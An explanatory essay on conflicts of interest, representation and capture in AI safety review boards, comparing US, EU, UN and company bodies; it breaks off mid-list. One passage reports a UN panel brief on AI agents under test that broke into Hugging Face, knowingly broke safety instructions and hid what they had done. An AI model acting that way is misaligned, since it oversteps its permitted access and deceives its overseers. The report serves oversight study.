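# Conflicts of interest and the composition of AI safety review boards

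## What does it mean for a board to be impartial or to represent interests?

An AI safety review board is a committee that examines artificial intelligence systems, or the rules that govern them, and advises or makes decisions on their safety. Governments, international organisations and several AI companies have set up such boards. The appointing authority, meaning the official, government or company that picks the members, has difficulty finding impartial experts because many of the people who understand the technology best work for the companies that build it, own shares in them, take research money from them, or have spent years campaigning against them.

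A board can be designed to screen out conflicts of interest or to balance them. An impartial board consists of experts who serve in a personal capacity and whom the appointing authority has screened for stakes in the outcome. An interest-balanced board accepts that members have stakes and divides its seats among groups with different interests, sometimes adding a few neutral members. The European Union has one AI body of each kind: a scientific panel of independent experts and an advisory forum of stakeholders.

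### One release decision, two boards

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the Treasury Secretary, but it remains unclear whether any third party checked it.

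Neither an impartial board nor a representative one made this decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, with little effect on the outcome.

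If an impartial board had been given the case, the appointing authority would already have turned away anyone who owned Anthropic shares or worked for Amazon, which develops its own models. The members would start by asking whether the bypass works reliably, what an attacker could do with the unguarded model that other public models do not already allow, and whether Anthropic's repair holds. They would then estimate the risk and perhaps make a recommendation.

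Companies could have a seat on an interest-balanced board. The industry member would bring up customers who had built products on the model, and the labour member would bring up people whose work would change with its release. A civil society member might ask who would suffer from misuse and who would lose access, while a security member would think first of hostile states. They could all read the same test results, but they would spend much of their time negotiating the terms of release, such as starting with vetted users, setting a deadline for repairs, and publishing a report afterwards.

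The contrast is not sharp, because both boards face questions of fact and of value. Experts can estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, but their expertise does not tell them how large a chance the public should accept, so they would fall back on their own values. The bargainers can reach a deal that satisfies all four groups, but that deal does not make a faulty safeguard work.

### Conflicts of interest and viewpoints

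Screening members for stakes requires defining which stakes matter. A widely used definition goes back to the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) distinguishes a professional's primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or, on a safety board, a sound judgment of danger. Secondary interests are the other things a person may properly want, above all money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest could unduly influence judgment about the primary one.

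The definition concerns a risk, so the conflict exists whether or not the person gives way to it. People with conflicts often resent this and ask others to look at their record instead. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter on medicine from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, builds on Thompson's work and gives two reasons against doing so. First, outsiders can rarely reconstruct a person's motives, and a serious attempt would mean prying into private lives. Second, many of the people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may see the mistake only after the damage is done. The second reason applies with some force to AI, because a wrong judgment about a model may come to light only once the public is using it.

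In the chapter, secondary interests include professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends as well as money. Rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly. The chapter does not claim that money corrupts people more than the other interests do.

The National Academies treat a member's existing opinions on the subject much more leniently than financial interests. Under their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), a person with strong views may join a committee if new evidence could still change them, and the Academies may then add members with contrasting views. Members also disclose any public positions they have taken on a central issue in the past five years. The Academies exclude anyone whose finances the committee's work could directly and predictably affect, as well as current employees, paid advisers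 and directors of organisations whose finances it could affect in the same way. Single assets worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds do not count, but income of any amount does. The Academies make an exception only when they cannot find the necessary expertise in any available person without a conflict, and they must then make the conflict public.

The National Academies' older *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) explains more plainly why bias is distinguished from conflict of interest. A conflict there means "something more than individual bias." It requires an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect.

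Suppose a researcher has argued for ten years that advanced AI systems will escape human control, and her grants, her students' prospects and her reputation all depend on that view. A colleague who made his name by calling the danger overblown is in the same position on the other side. Neither owns shares in an AI company. By Thompson's reasoning, both have a secondary interest, because a board's verdict could raise or lower their standing. Under the Academies' rules, they merely have viewpoints and may serve, preferably together. The 2003 policy came closer to addressing the problem in one respect, because it kept people off committees whose central purpose was to review their own work. It would have barred the first researcher from a committee evaluating a safety test she invented, but not from one evaluating the danger itself, although the second verdict might matter more to her career.

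A committee can satisfy a financial conflict-of-interest test and still lean one way, a problem critics have raised outside AI. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* concerns a committee considering whether federally funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of its 13 members had used animals in research, and only three had any expertise in the alternatives. The Institute is an advocacy group with a side in the dispute, and the members' backgrounds cannot show that anyone judged badly.

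A wider definition has drawbacks too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, gave up equity in the company to lead CAISI in 2026 and was out after four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* relays a report that White House officials were worried about his remaining association with Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. A rule against associations may keep out bias, but the appointing authority can also use it as a respectable reason to keep out people it dislikes. Thompson himself has warned against going too far. Harvard's Ash Center recounts an example from Thompson and Archon Fung in which officials barred an economist from working on federal student loan policy because she had a student loan.

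### Whom a member speaks for

A board member can serve in a personal capacity or as a representative. A trade union's economist who serves in a personal capacity contributes what she knows about work and wages, and has no obligation to the union in her board work. As a representative, she would be there to argue the union's case, and nobody would expect her to be neutral. The Academies accept only members who serve in a personal capacity. Under their 2003 policy, a committee might need an "industrial" or an "environmental" perspective, but no member sat as the representative of either.

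Interest-balanced boards may also have neutral members, who represent none of the opposing groups. A typical example is a chair who votes only to break ties. Lay members, a separate category, are neither experts in the field nor representatives of an organised interest, and an appointing authority may want them on either kind of board.

The usual idea of a conflict of interest doesn't quite fit a board member who represents a group. The economist has her seat because of her tie to her union, so it makes little sense to count that tie against her. Her position is closer to what the Academies' chapter on medicine calls a conflict of obligation, in which a person has two legitimate duties that conflict. A personal financial stake in an AI company would still be a conflict of interest, because it could lead her to act against the union's interests as easily as the public's.

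In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke called Parliament a deliberative assembly with a single interest, that of the whole nation, rather than a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. An interest-balanced board is intended to be rather like the congress Burke rejected. How far it resembles one depends on whether its members are delegates, who follow the wishes of those who sent them, or trustees, who follow their own judgment. For example, a company's delegate has to ask head office before accepting a later release date, while a trustee can accept it without asking.

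Calling someone a representative also leaves open what she has to do to be one. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, distinguished four senses of the word, which the union's seat can illustrate. In the formal sense, representation depends on who appointed the member and who can hold her to account, so her claim is weak if a minister chose her without asking the union. In the descriptive sense, she represents workers if she resembles them, and in the symbolic sense, if they accept her as standing for them. In the substantive sense, she represents them if what she does serves their interests. A member can represent workers in one sense but not another. For example, a former warehouse worker may resemble the people she speaks for but vote against their interests, while a lawyer who has never worked in a warehouse may serve them well.

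The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on almost any account, representation leaves something out. A board with seats for industry, labour, civil society and security has no obvious place for a small developer or for users in another country.

### Advice and binding decisions

A binding board can stop a release or attach conditions that the company must obey, while an advisory board can only give its opinion. CAISI, though not a board, illustrates the difference. All five major US AI developers agreed to let it test models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments by the time of the 2026 agreements. Yet, as Transformer points out, nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. In June 2026 the administration also stopped it from publishing its assessments, which removed an adviser's main way of making itself hard to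 ignore.

A body can have influence without legal power, though. Britain's AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, but according to Transformer it has more influence in government because it has far more money and staff, and has senior people who work close to ministers.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a nominally voluntary framework under which developers give the US government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suspects that companies go along because resisting would be worse for them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

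Some people want institutions with openly binding powers. Rasser proposes a statutory review agency with safeguards against capture. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body modeled on FINRA, which oversees parts of the US financial sector, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Industry leadership is in tension with independence, and the more such a body could forbid, the more a company would gain from having friends on it.

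### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the gradual shift of a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards a group that it oversees. The classic source is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase never appears in it. George Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He held that an industry gains more from control over who may enter its market than from a subsidy, which new firms would arrive to share. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

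He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to the roads. His equation was

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + *c* × (average length of rail haul) + *d* × (share of roads with a good surface).

All three coefficients were positive, as he expected. States set looser weight limits where farmers had many trucks, where railways ran mostly long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where roads could bear heavier loads. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that railways wrote the limits. The evidence from Texas and Louisiana is more direct. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one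 railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the train.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to the habit, which they trace to Stigler, of reading the purpose of a rule from its effects. Almost any regulation leaves somebody better off, so a search for winners will always succeed. They ask for three things before anyone speaks of capture:

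- an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They concede that this standard may miss some real cases, but they think the opposite error is far more common. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, while under strong capture it would be better off if the government scrapped or replaced the arrangement.

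The first requirement is the hardest to meet. Engstrom (2013) observes that every claim of capture depends on a prior idea of the public interest, and so on a guess at what an uncaptured regulator would have done. Daniel Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can provide that standard. Even a stated purpose is hard to find for the review of AI models in the United States, because the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

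Rasser says of the June shutdown that when private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes, that is the very definition of capture. By Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard, capture is only a suspicion here. One order is not a repeated pattern, nobody has shown that it harmed the public on balance, and Amazon's warning about a competitor is consistent with either self-interest or honest concern. The worry in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that officials could mute the testing centre's findings in deference to the technology industry, is also only a suspicion by that standard.

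Capture could make an AI board stricter or more lenient. Established companies could press it to require tests that only they can afford, which would keep competitors out, as in Stigler's account of control of entry. They could also press it to approve models with little scrutiny, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Carpenter and Moss allow that unions or activists can also bend regulation to their own ends. Giving seats to the industry's opponents may check the industry, but it also puts more groups in a position to capture the board.

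### Legitimacy and the basis for comparison

Legitimacy here means that people accept a body's right to decide or advise, even when they dislike the result. It depends on people's attitudes, so a legitimate board can still be wrong. In 2003 the National Academies gave a practical reason to care about legitimacy: a sound report achieves little if the people it ought to influence reject it, and an allegation of conflict or imbalance can be enough to make them do so. Impartial and interest-balanced boards offer the losing side different reasons to accept a decision: that nobody who made it stood to gain, if the board is impartial, or that someone on the board argued their side, if it is interest-balanced.

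The two designs should be compared on representation, legitimacy and capture, which each require different evidence. Assessing representation requires knowing which groups had a voice and whether it changed anything. The evidence for legitimacy is what people think of a board after it has ruled against them, and the evidence for capture is a series of decisions influenced by an interested party. A design may do well on one outcome and badly on another. If Anthropic and Amazon had both had seats in June 2026, each could have argued its case openly, but each would also have had a vote on a product that one of them sold and the other competed with.

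## Who sits on the public bodies that advise on AI safety?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, created two advisory boards: an impartial Scientific Panel of 60 experts, and an Advisory Forum that balances interests, with members from industry, civil society and academia. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints the members of both. Its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointments on June 1, 2026. Members serve for two years and can only advise, though the law gives the panel's experts some tools that the forum's members lack.

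### The EU's panel of experts

The panel mainly serves the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) listed tasks such as helping to assess models with benchmarks and advising on which models pose a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra legal duties. National authorities that police AI products can also ask the panel for help.

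The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which lays down the panel's rules, an alert needs the support of a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. The panel can prepare one on its own initiative. The member in charge of a task can also request a company's internal information if at least a third of the panel supports the request, but the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or sees a risk to confidentiality. An alert does not oblige a company to do anything. The Commission decides whether to use its own powers, which under the Act include telling a company to withdraw a model.

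The European Commission chose the experts from people who answered a public call. It had to pick at least one and no more than three nationals of each EU country, provided that suitable people applied. At least four-fifths of the experts had to come from the EU or the three other countries in the European Economic Area. Between equally qualified candidates, the Commission had to prefer the under-represented gender. Its published list includes people from all 27 member states. Eleven of the 60 experts come from outside the European Economic Area, among them Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI. Most of the experts work at universities, and the rest for civil society groups, independent research organisations or bodies linked to the public sector.

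Under the independence test in Article 10 of the regulation, experts may not, at any time during their term, work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models in a way that could affect their independence. The test covers far more than the few companies that build the most advanced models, since a firm that sells software for reading X-rays may also be a provider. Experts must also declare any interest that compromises their independence, or that others could reasonably think does, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration whenever those circumstances change.

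The test leaves several cases unclear. Owning shares does not make someone an employee or normally involve the kind of contract the test seems to cover, and Article 10 sets no limit on holdings comparable to the National Academies' $15,000 limit. Grants are harder to classify because if a company pays for a professor's laboratory, the contract is usually with her university, and officials would have to decide whether it counts as hers. They would face the same question about someone whose employer tests models for AI companies for a fee.

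The employment test applies only during a member's term, so it doesn't cover past jobs. Miles Brundage, one of the two Americans on the panel, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Such experience is useful to an office that has to understand how AI companies work. Former employees in general may also keep old loyalties, resentments or shares, but only the shares are likely to appear in a declaration of interests.

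Much therefore depends on the declarations and on what officials do with them. The Commission publishes them with the experts' biographies, so a journalist or a rival company can look for omissions. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre share the job of identifying and managing conflicts, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert who fails to meet the requirements. The Commission also considers possible conflicts when it assigns a task, so an expert with a tie to one company could stay on the panel and work on other companies' models.

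The panel has had little time to show how any of this works in practice. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. It also discussed how far people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. The Commission's account lists these topics but no conclusions, so it offers no evidence on whether members' ties affected what they said.

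### The EU's forum of stakeholders

Members of the Advisory Forum don't have to be independent of AI companies, because the forum exists partly to hear from those companies. The Act calls for a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small firms and large ones. Academics also have seats and come closest to being neutral. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity are permanent members, as are the organisations that write technical standards.

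The forum advises on the whole Act, including standards and the practical difficulties of applying the law. Companies have a lot at stake in the standards, since following an official one makes it easier to show that a product complies. A large company may be able to afford a standard that a start-up cannot, which is presumably why the Act balances large firms with small ones, as well as industry with civil society.

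The forum has no power to issue a qualified alert. The EU lets interested parties advise on general rules, but it leaves formal warnings about one company's model to experts who do not work for that company's competitors. In the American dispute of June 2026, by contrast, the warning about Anthropic's models came from Amazon. The EU's experts can still hear from companies, because the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders if at least three experts ask for one. The Commission then has to publish who took part and what they concluded.

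### How the UN chose its panel

The United Nations also has a panel of independent experts, but people who work for AI companies may join it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and can add short briefs on specific topics. They may not cover military uses or prescribe policy, and they have no regulator to alert.

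More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the telecommunications agency ITU, the education and science agency UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General then recommended 40 people. He had to weigh expertise, gender and geography, consider governments' nominations, and choose no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation.

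The result looks representative in Pitkin's descriptive sense. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from 37 countries. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. At a United Nations briefing in July, a reporter for Canadian Broadcasting, who Ressa said was both Filipino and Canadian, told the two that she had never felt so represented by a panel.

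However, a member's nationality is only a rough guide to whose circumstances they know. The members from Senegal, Iran, Egypt, Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis all work at universities in North America or Switzerland. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two people on the panel, the maximum the rules allow per institution.

The General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the panel on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information service in Europe (UNRIC), records that the United States, which voted against along with Paraguay, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way," according to the Inquirer.

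Ukraine abstained because of one member, Russia's nominee. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN lists the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. He runs only a department of the bank, but the objection does not depend on his rank, because a member who serves in a personal capacity may find it hard to contradict a government that nominated him and controls his employer. The same could apply to other governments' nominees, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so it did not have to compare them.

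### Company employees on the UN panel

Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce as well as a professor at Stanford. Each would have to give up the company job to sit on the EU's panel. Several other members have founded or run smaller firms. For example, Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI.

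With 65 applicants for every seat, the UN could surely have found 40 people who did not work for technology companies, but it might have had to give up some regional experience. An appointing authority has far fewer candidates to choose from when it wants an expert from a particular region who has worked on large AI projects. Abebe Tadesse is Ethiopian and works on AI in Africa, and excluding him because of his employer would have removed some of the regional experience that the panel was supposed to include. The EU's panel combined strict rules on employment with a wide spread of nationalities, but it drew mostly on Europe, which has many universities with AI departments.

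Under the final UN resolution, candidates for the UN panel have to disclose their conflicts of interest, and members have to keep doing so. A draft from the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The final resolution dropped the reference to perceived conflicts and covers interests that may affect impartiality, which leaves a candidate more room to omit a tie that she considers harmless but others might not. The EU's rules do include interests that others could reasonably perceive as a problem.

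The resolution also has no provision for publishing what members disclose, although it requires the UN to make donations to the panel public. People outside the UN can learn from a short biography that Barral works for Google DeepMind, but not whether she holds shares in its parent company or who funds the research of the many professors on the panel.

An event in New York on September 21, 2026, shows why this matters even when a member has done nothing wrong. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* describes a reporter asking about public warnings from former employees of AI companies. One had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and another had recently left Google DeepMind, where Barral is an executive. Barral, speaking as a member of the panel, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful." Her employer would benefit if the public took such warnings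 less seriously. But Ressa and Bengio, who do not work for AI companies, made similar points there, and Bengio has often warned about the dangers of AI. The remark is weak evidence of bias, but a listener who already distrusted Google would have had reason to discount it.

On the same day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

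A panel captured by the industry is very unlikely to have written this, since the finding about training methods affects every company that builds such agents. The report is a weaker test of the four company employees' independence, because none of them works for OpenAI and three work for its competitors. The fourth works for Microsoft, which competes with OpenAI in some markets but has also invested heavily in it. A report on an accident at Google or Meta would show more about how the panel handles its members' ties.

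### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

The UN Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published an objection, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accept that members serve in a personal capacity, do not doubt the members' integrity, and say that missing information is not evidence of capture. But they object that the panel asks for trust without giving readers the means to check whether it deserves it.

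Part of the complaint is about money. The report disclosed funding from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It did not give the amount, form or conditions of each contribution, and it included no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish full declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does, and to set up a standing committee with rules on recusal. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular piece of work.

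The researchers also think that the report gives too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They write that these emphases resemble the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. In the National Academies' terms, this is a problem of viewpoint rather than conflict of interest, and declarations would do little to solve it. Bengio's concern about advanced AI and his role as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, are already public. A declaration could not show whether the report gave so much space to catastrophic risk because the evidence was strong or because he chaired the panel. To judge that, readers would need to know how the panel chose its priorities, so the researchers also ask it to publish its methods and a record of its discussions.

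The co-chairs had described some of this to governments on June 19. According to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the whole panel identified seven themes, and members chose the working groups where they could contribute most. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the text. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent editorial decisions, and any member could join its meetings too.

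These arrangements would make it harder for one person to slip something into the report unnoticed. But they protect the members from each other, and the Umeå researchers were asking about protection for readers. Ressa told the assembled governments that the panel had felt the pull of governments and of an industry that funds much of the field, and that it had "held the line." She may well be right, but her audience had no way to check this.

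Ressa also argued that because forty people from different backgrounds had to agree, they moved towards the centre, and the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling." If so, a company's employee could not have put in a reassuring claim that the other members rejected, but she might have been able to keep out an alarming one without allies. Whether she could depends on what the panel means by consensus. At the July briefing Ressa called the report the minimum on which all the members agreed, but the report states that "no member endorses every point." Until the panel publishes its threshold for agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether one member could block a finding.

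The panel has a better answer to the worry that governments could influence its findings. Governments approve the summaries of reports by the IPCC, the climate science panel, line by line, and Tucker and colleagues wondered whether the AI panel faced anything similar. The UN says the panel's findings need no UN review or approval. Bengio said in July that people who had watched the bargaining over climate summaries advised the panel to keep its scientific work separate from policy discussions. He argued that facts and preferences are different, and that mixing them compromises the facts. Governments discuss policy at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

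McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the separation can be so clean. The panel has to decide what counts as an opportunity or a risk before it can collect evidence about either, and those decisions involve political judgments. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel selected the parts of the scientific literature that matter for policy. Although this does not make the evidence unreliable, a panel with different members might have written a different report from the same studies, so its composition would matter even if no member had financial ties.

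Oweke, who negotiated on the AI panel for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes that those countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration. Richer countries strongly opposed this. Almost everybody agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, but governments could not agree on detailed rules and passed a vague resolution instead. At the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member states settles the policy on conflicts of interest. The AI panel, which is kept further from governments, leaves this to its co-chairs and vice-chairs, who sit on the panel themselves and would be writing rules for their own conduct.

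Later in the year the dispute turned to donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. How serious this is depends on who gave what to whom and whether the donor still stands to gain from the company. A foundation that once gave money to a laboratory differs from an investor who holds its shares. Itemised declarations would have let readers make that distinction.

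### Boards with chief executives on them

Alongside the scientific panel, the UN's telecommunications agency has set up a commission that openly includes company leaders. *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, an article on the progressive American news site Common Dreams, relays an Axios report on the commission's membership. The chief executive of Salesforce, whose chief scientist sits on the scientific panel, co-chairs the commission with the president of Rwanda. The other members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic and officials from several countries.

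A commission like this has representative members, but it is not balanced as the EU's forum is meant to be. The members Axios reported include several companies that make or sell AI, but no trade union, consumer group or other organisation that regularly opposes them. Governments might oppose them, but many also want their investment. The commission's stated aims include trust and safety, but also building AI infrastructure and speeding up the use of AI in health and education, so it promotes AI as much as it reviews it.

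In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. More than half of the members were chief executives of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials also had seats, so the board included critics of the companies, but they were outnumbered. In January 2025, the incoming Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, which also ended the board.

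### How many experts have no ties?

People who defend having company employees on such bodies usually argue that independent experts are scarce. The argument has some support, since private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to figures Ressa quoted in July. Most people who have worked on the most advanced systems have therefore done so at a company. Oweke adds that industry also pays for much of the research done elsewhere, which steers that research towards commercial uses and away from the effects on society.

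Experts who do not currently work for an AI company are easy enough to find. The EU found 60, with at least one from each member state. Experts with no ties of any kind are scarce, and the EU did not look for them. A professor may have a company grant and former students at several AI companies. Someone at a non-profit may receive no company money but rely on a few donors who have strong opinions about AI or investments in it.

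The panel's critics also have ties. Virginia Dignum, one of the Umeå researchers, sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the researchers' laboratory has grants from the EU and from a Swedish private foundation. They disclosed all this at the end of their article. Disqualifying people for such connections would leave hardly anyone who knows enough to judge the panel.

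Some experts also advise several bodies. Bengio is the only person on both the EU's panel and the UN's, and he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Some 30 governments and several international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel. These roles don't create financial conflicts with one another, but when all three bodies issue similar warnings, a government should not count them as three fully separate opinions.

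Even a panel with no ties to the companies would depend on them for much of its evidence. Tucker and colleagues note that the UN report warned against relying on developers' assessments of their own systems, then used developers' figures for many of its claims about what AI can do. Ressa said at the July briefing that only the developers can see how their systems behave in the real world, and that everyone else gets what they choose to share. The EU's panel has a procedure for asking the Commission to demand a company's data, but the UN's panel has to work with what others publish or agree to tell it.

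## How independent are the boards that AI companies set up?

Boards inside AI companies could in principle see information that outside panels have to ask for, such as unpublished test results and plans for new models. But the company usually writes the board's rules, chooses its first members and decides what to tell them. A board's independence depends on who can appoint and remove its members, who pays them, whether they may own shares in the company, which company decisions they can block and what they publish.

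None of the three best-known boards does well on every point. Meta's Oversight Board publishes its decisions and can bind the company, but only on individual social media posts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, but it shares members with the company's board. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, but their main job is to choose its directors, and they don't review models.

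### Two early failures

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, eight outsiders who would advise it on questions such as face recognition. One of them was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, gave up his seat. Google dissolved the council on April 4, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met.

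The employees objected to James's viewpoint, and a declaration of interests would not have resolved that objection. She was not an expert on AI, so her seat made most sense as a way of representing conservatives. But Google had not set up the council as a representative body, and it had no agreed reason for including her.

In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and the company paused the project.

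Axon's board could only advise, so the company was free to go ahead over its objection. The public resignations had more effect than the vote. However, members who resign can no longer object to the next product.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants to avoid such failures: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it gets. The paper compares the options for each choice and does not prescribe a single design.

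The choices a company makes in designing a board depend on each other. Google's council failed over its membership before anyone could test the rest of its design. Axon had listened to its board's members before, but the board had no binding vote. Even a binding vote achieves little if the members have no staff to investigate a problem, or if the company can keep the problem from them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

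Meta gave its Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post on services such as Facebook and Instagram, a separate legal structure. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, set up in 2019 with $130 million, so the company cannot take the money back after a decision it dislikes. But it can decide whether to add more when the money runs low. Meta also picked the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other early members.

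The Oversight Board's decisions to leave a post up or take it down are binding on Meta. The board has made more than 200 of these decisions, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). It has also made more than 300 recommendations, mostly about broader policy. Meta may reject these, but by the board's own count has adopted about 75 per cent of them in whole or in part.

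That is a high rate for advice that a company is free to ignore, but it's hard to interpret. The rate counts partial adoption as a success and gives a small change in wording the same weight as a costly change in policy. A board that wants to be effective may also avoid recommendations it expects the company to refuse. A better test would be how often Meta adopted recommendations that would cost it money, as judged by someone outside the board.

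Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos are themselves members of the Oversight Board, so they are recommending their own model when they urge AI companies to copy much of it. They want AI companies to consider outside bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. At a minimum, each body should have:

- funding that the company cannot withdraw;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause;
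- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change;
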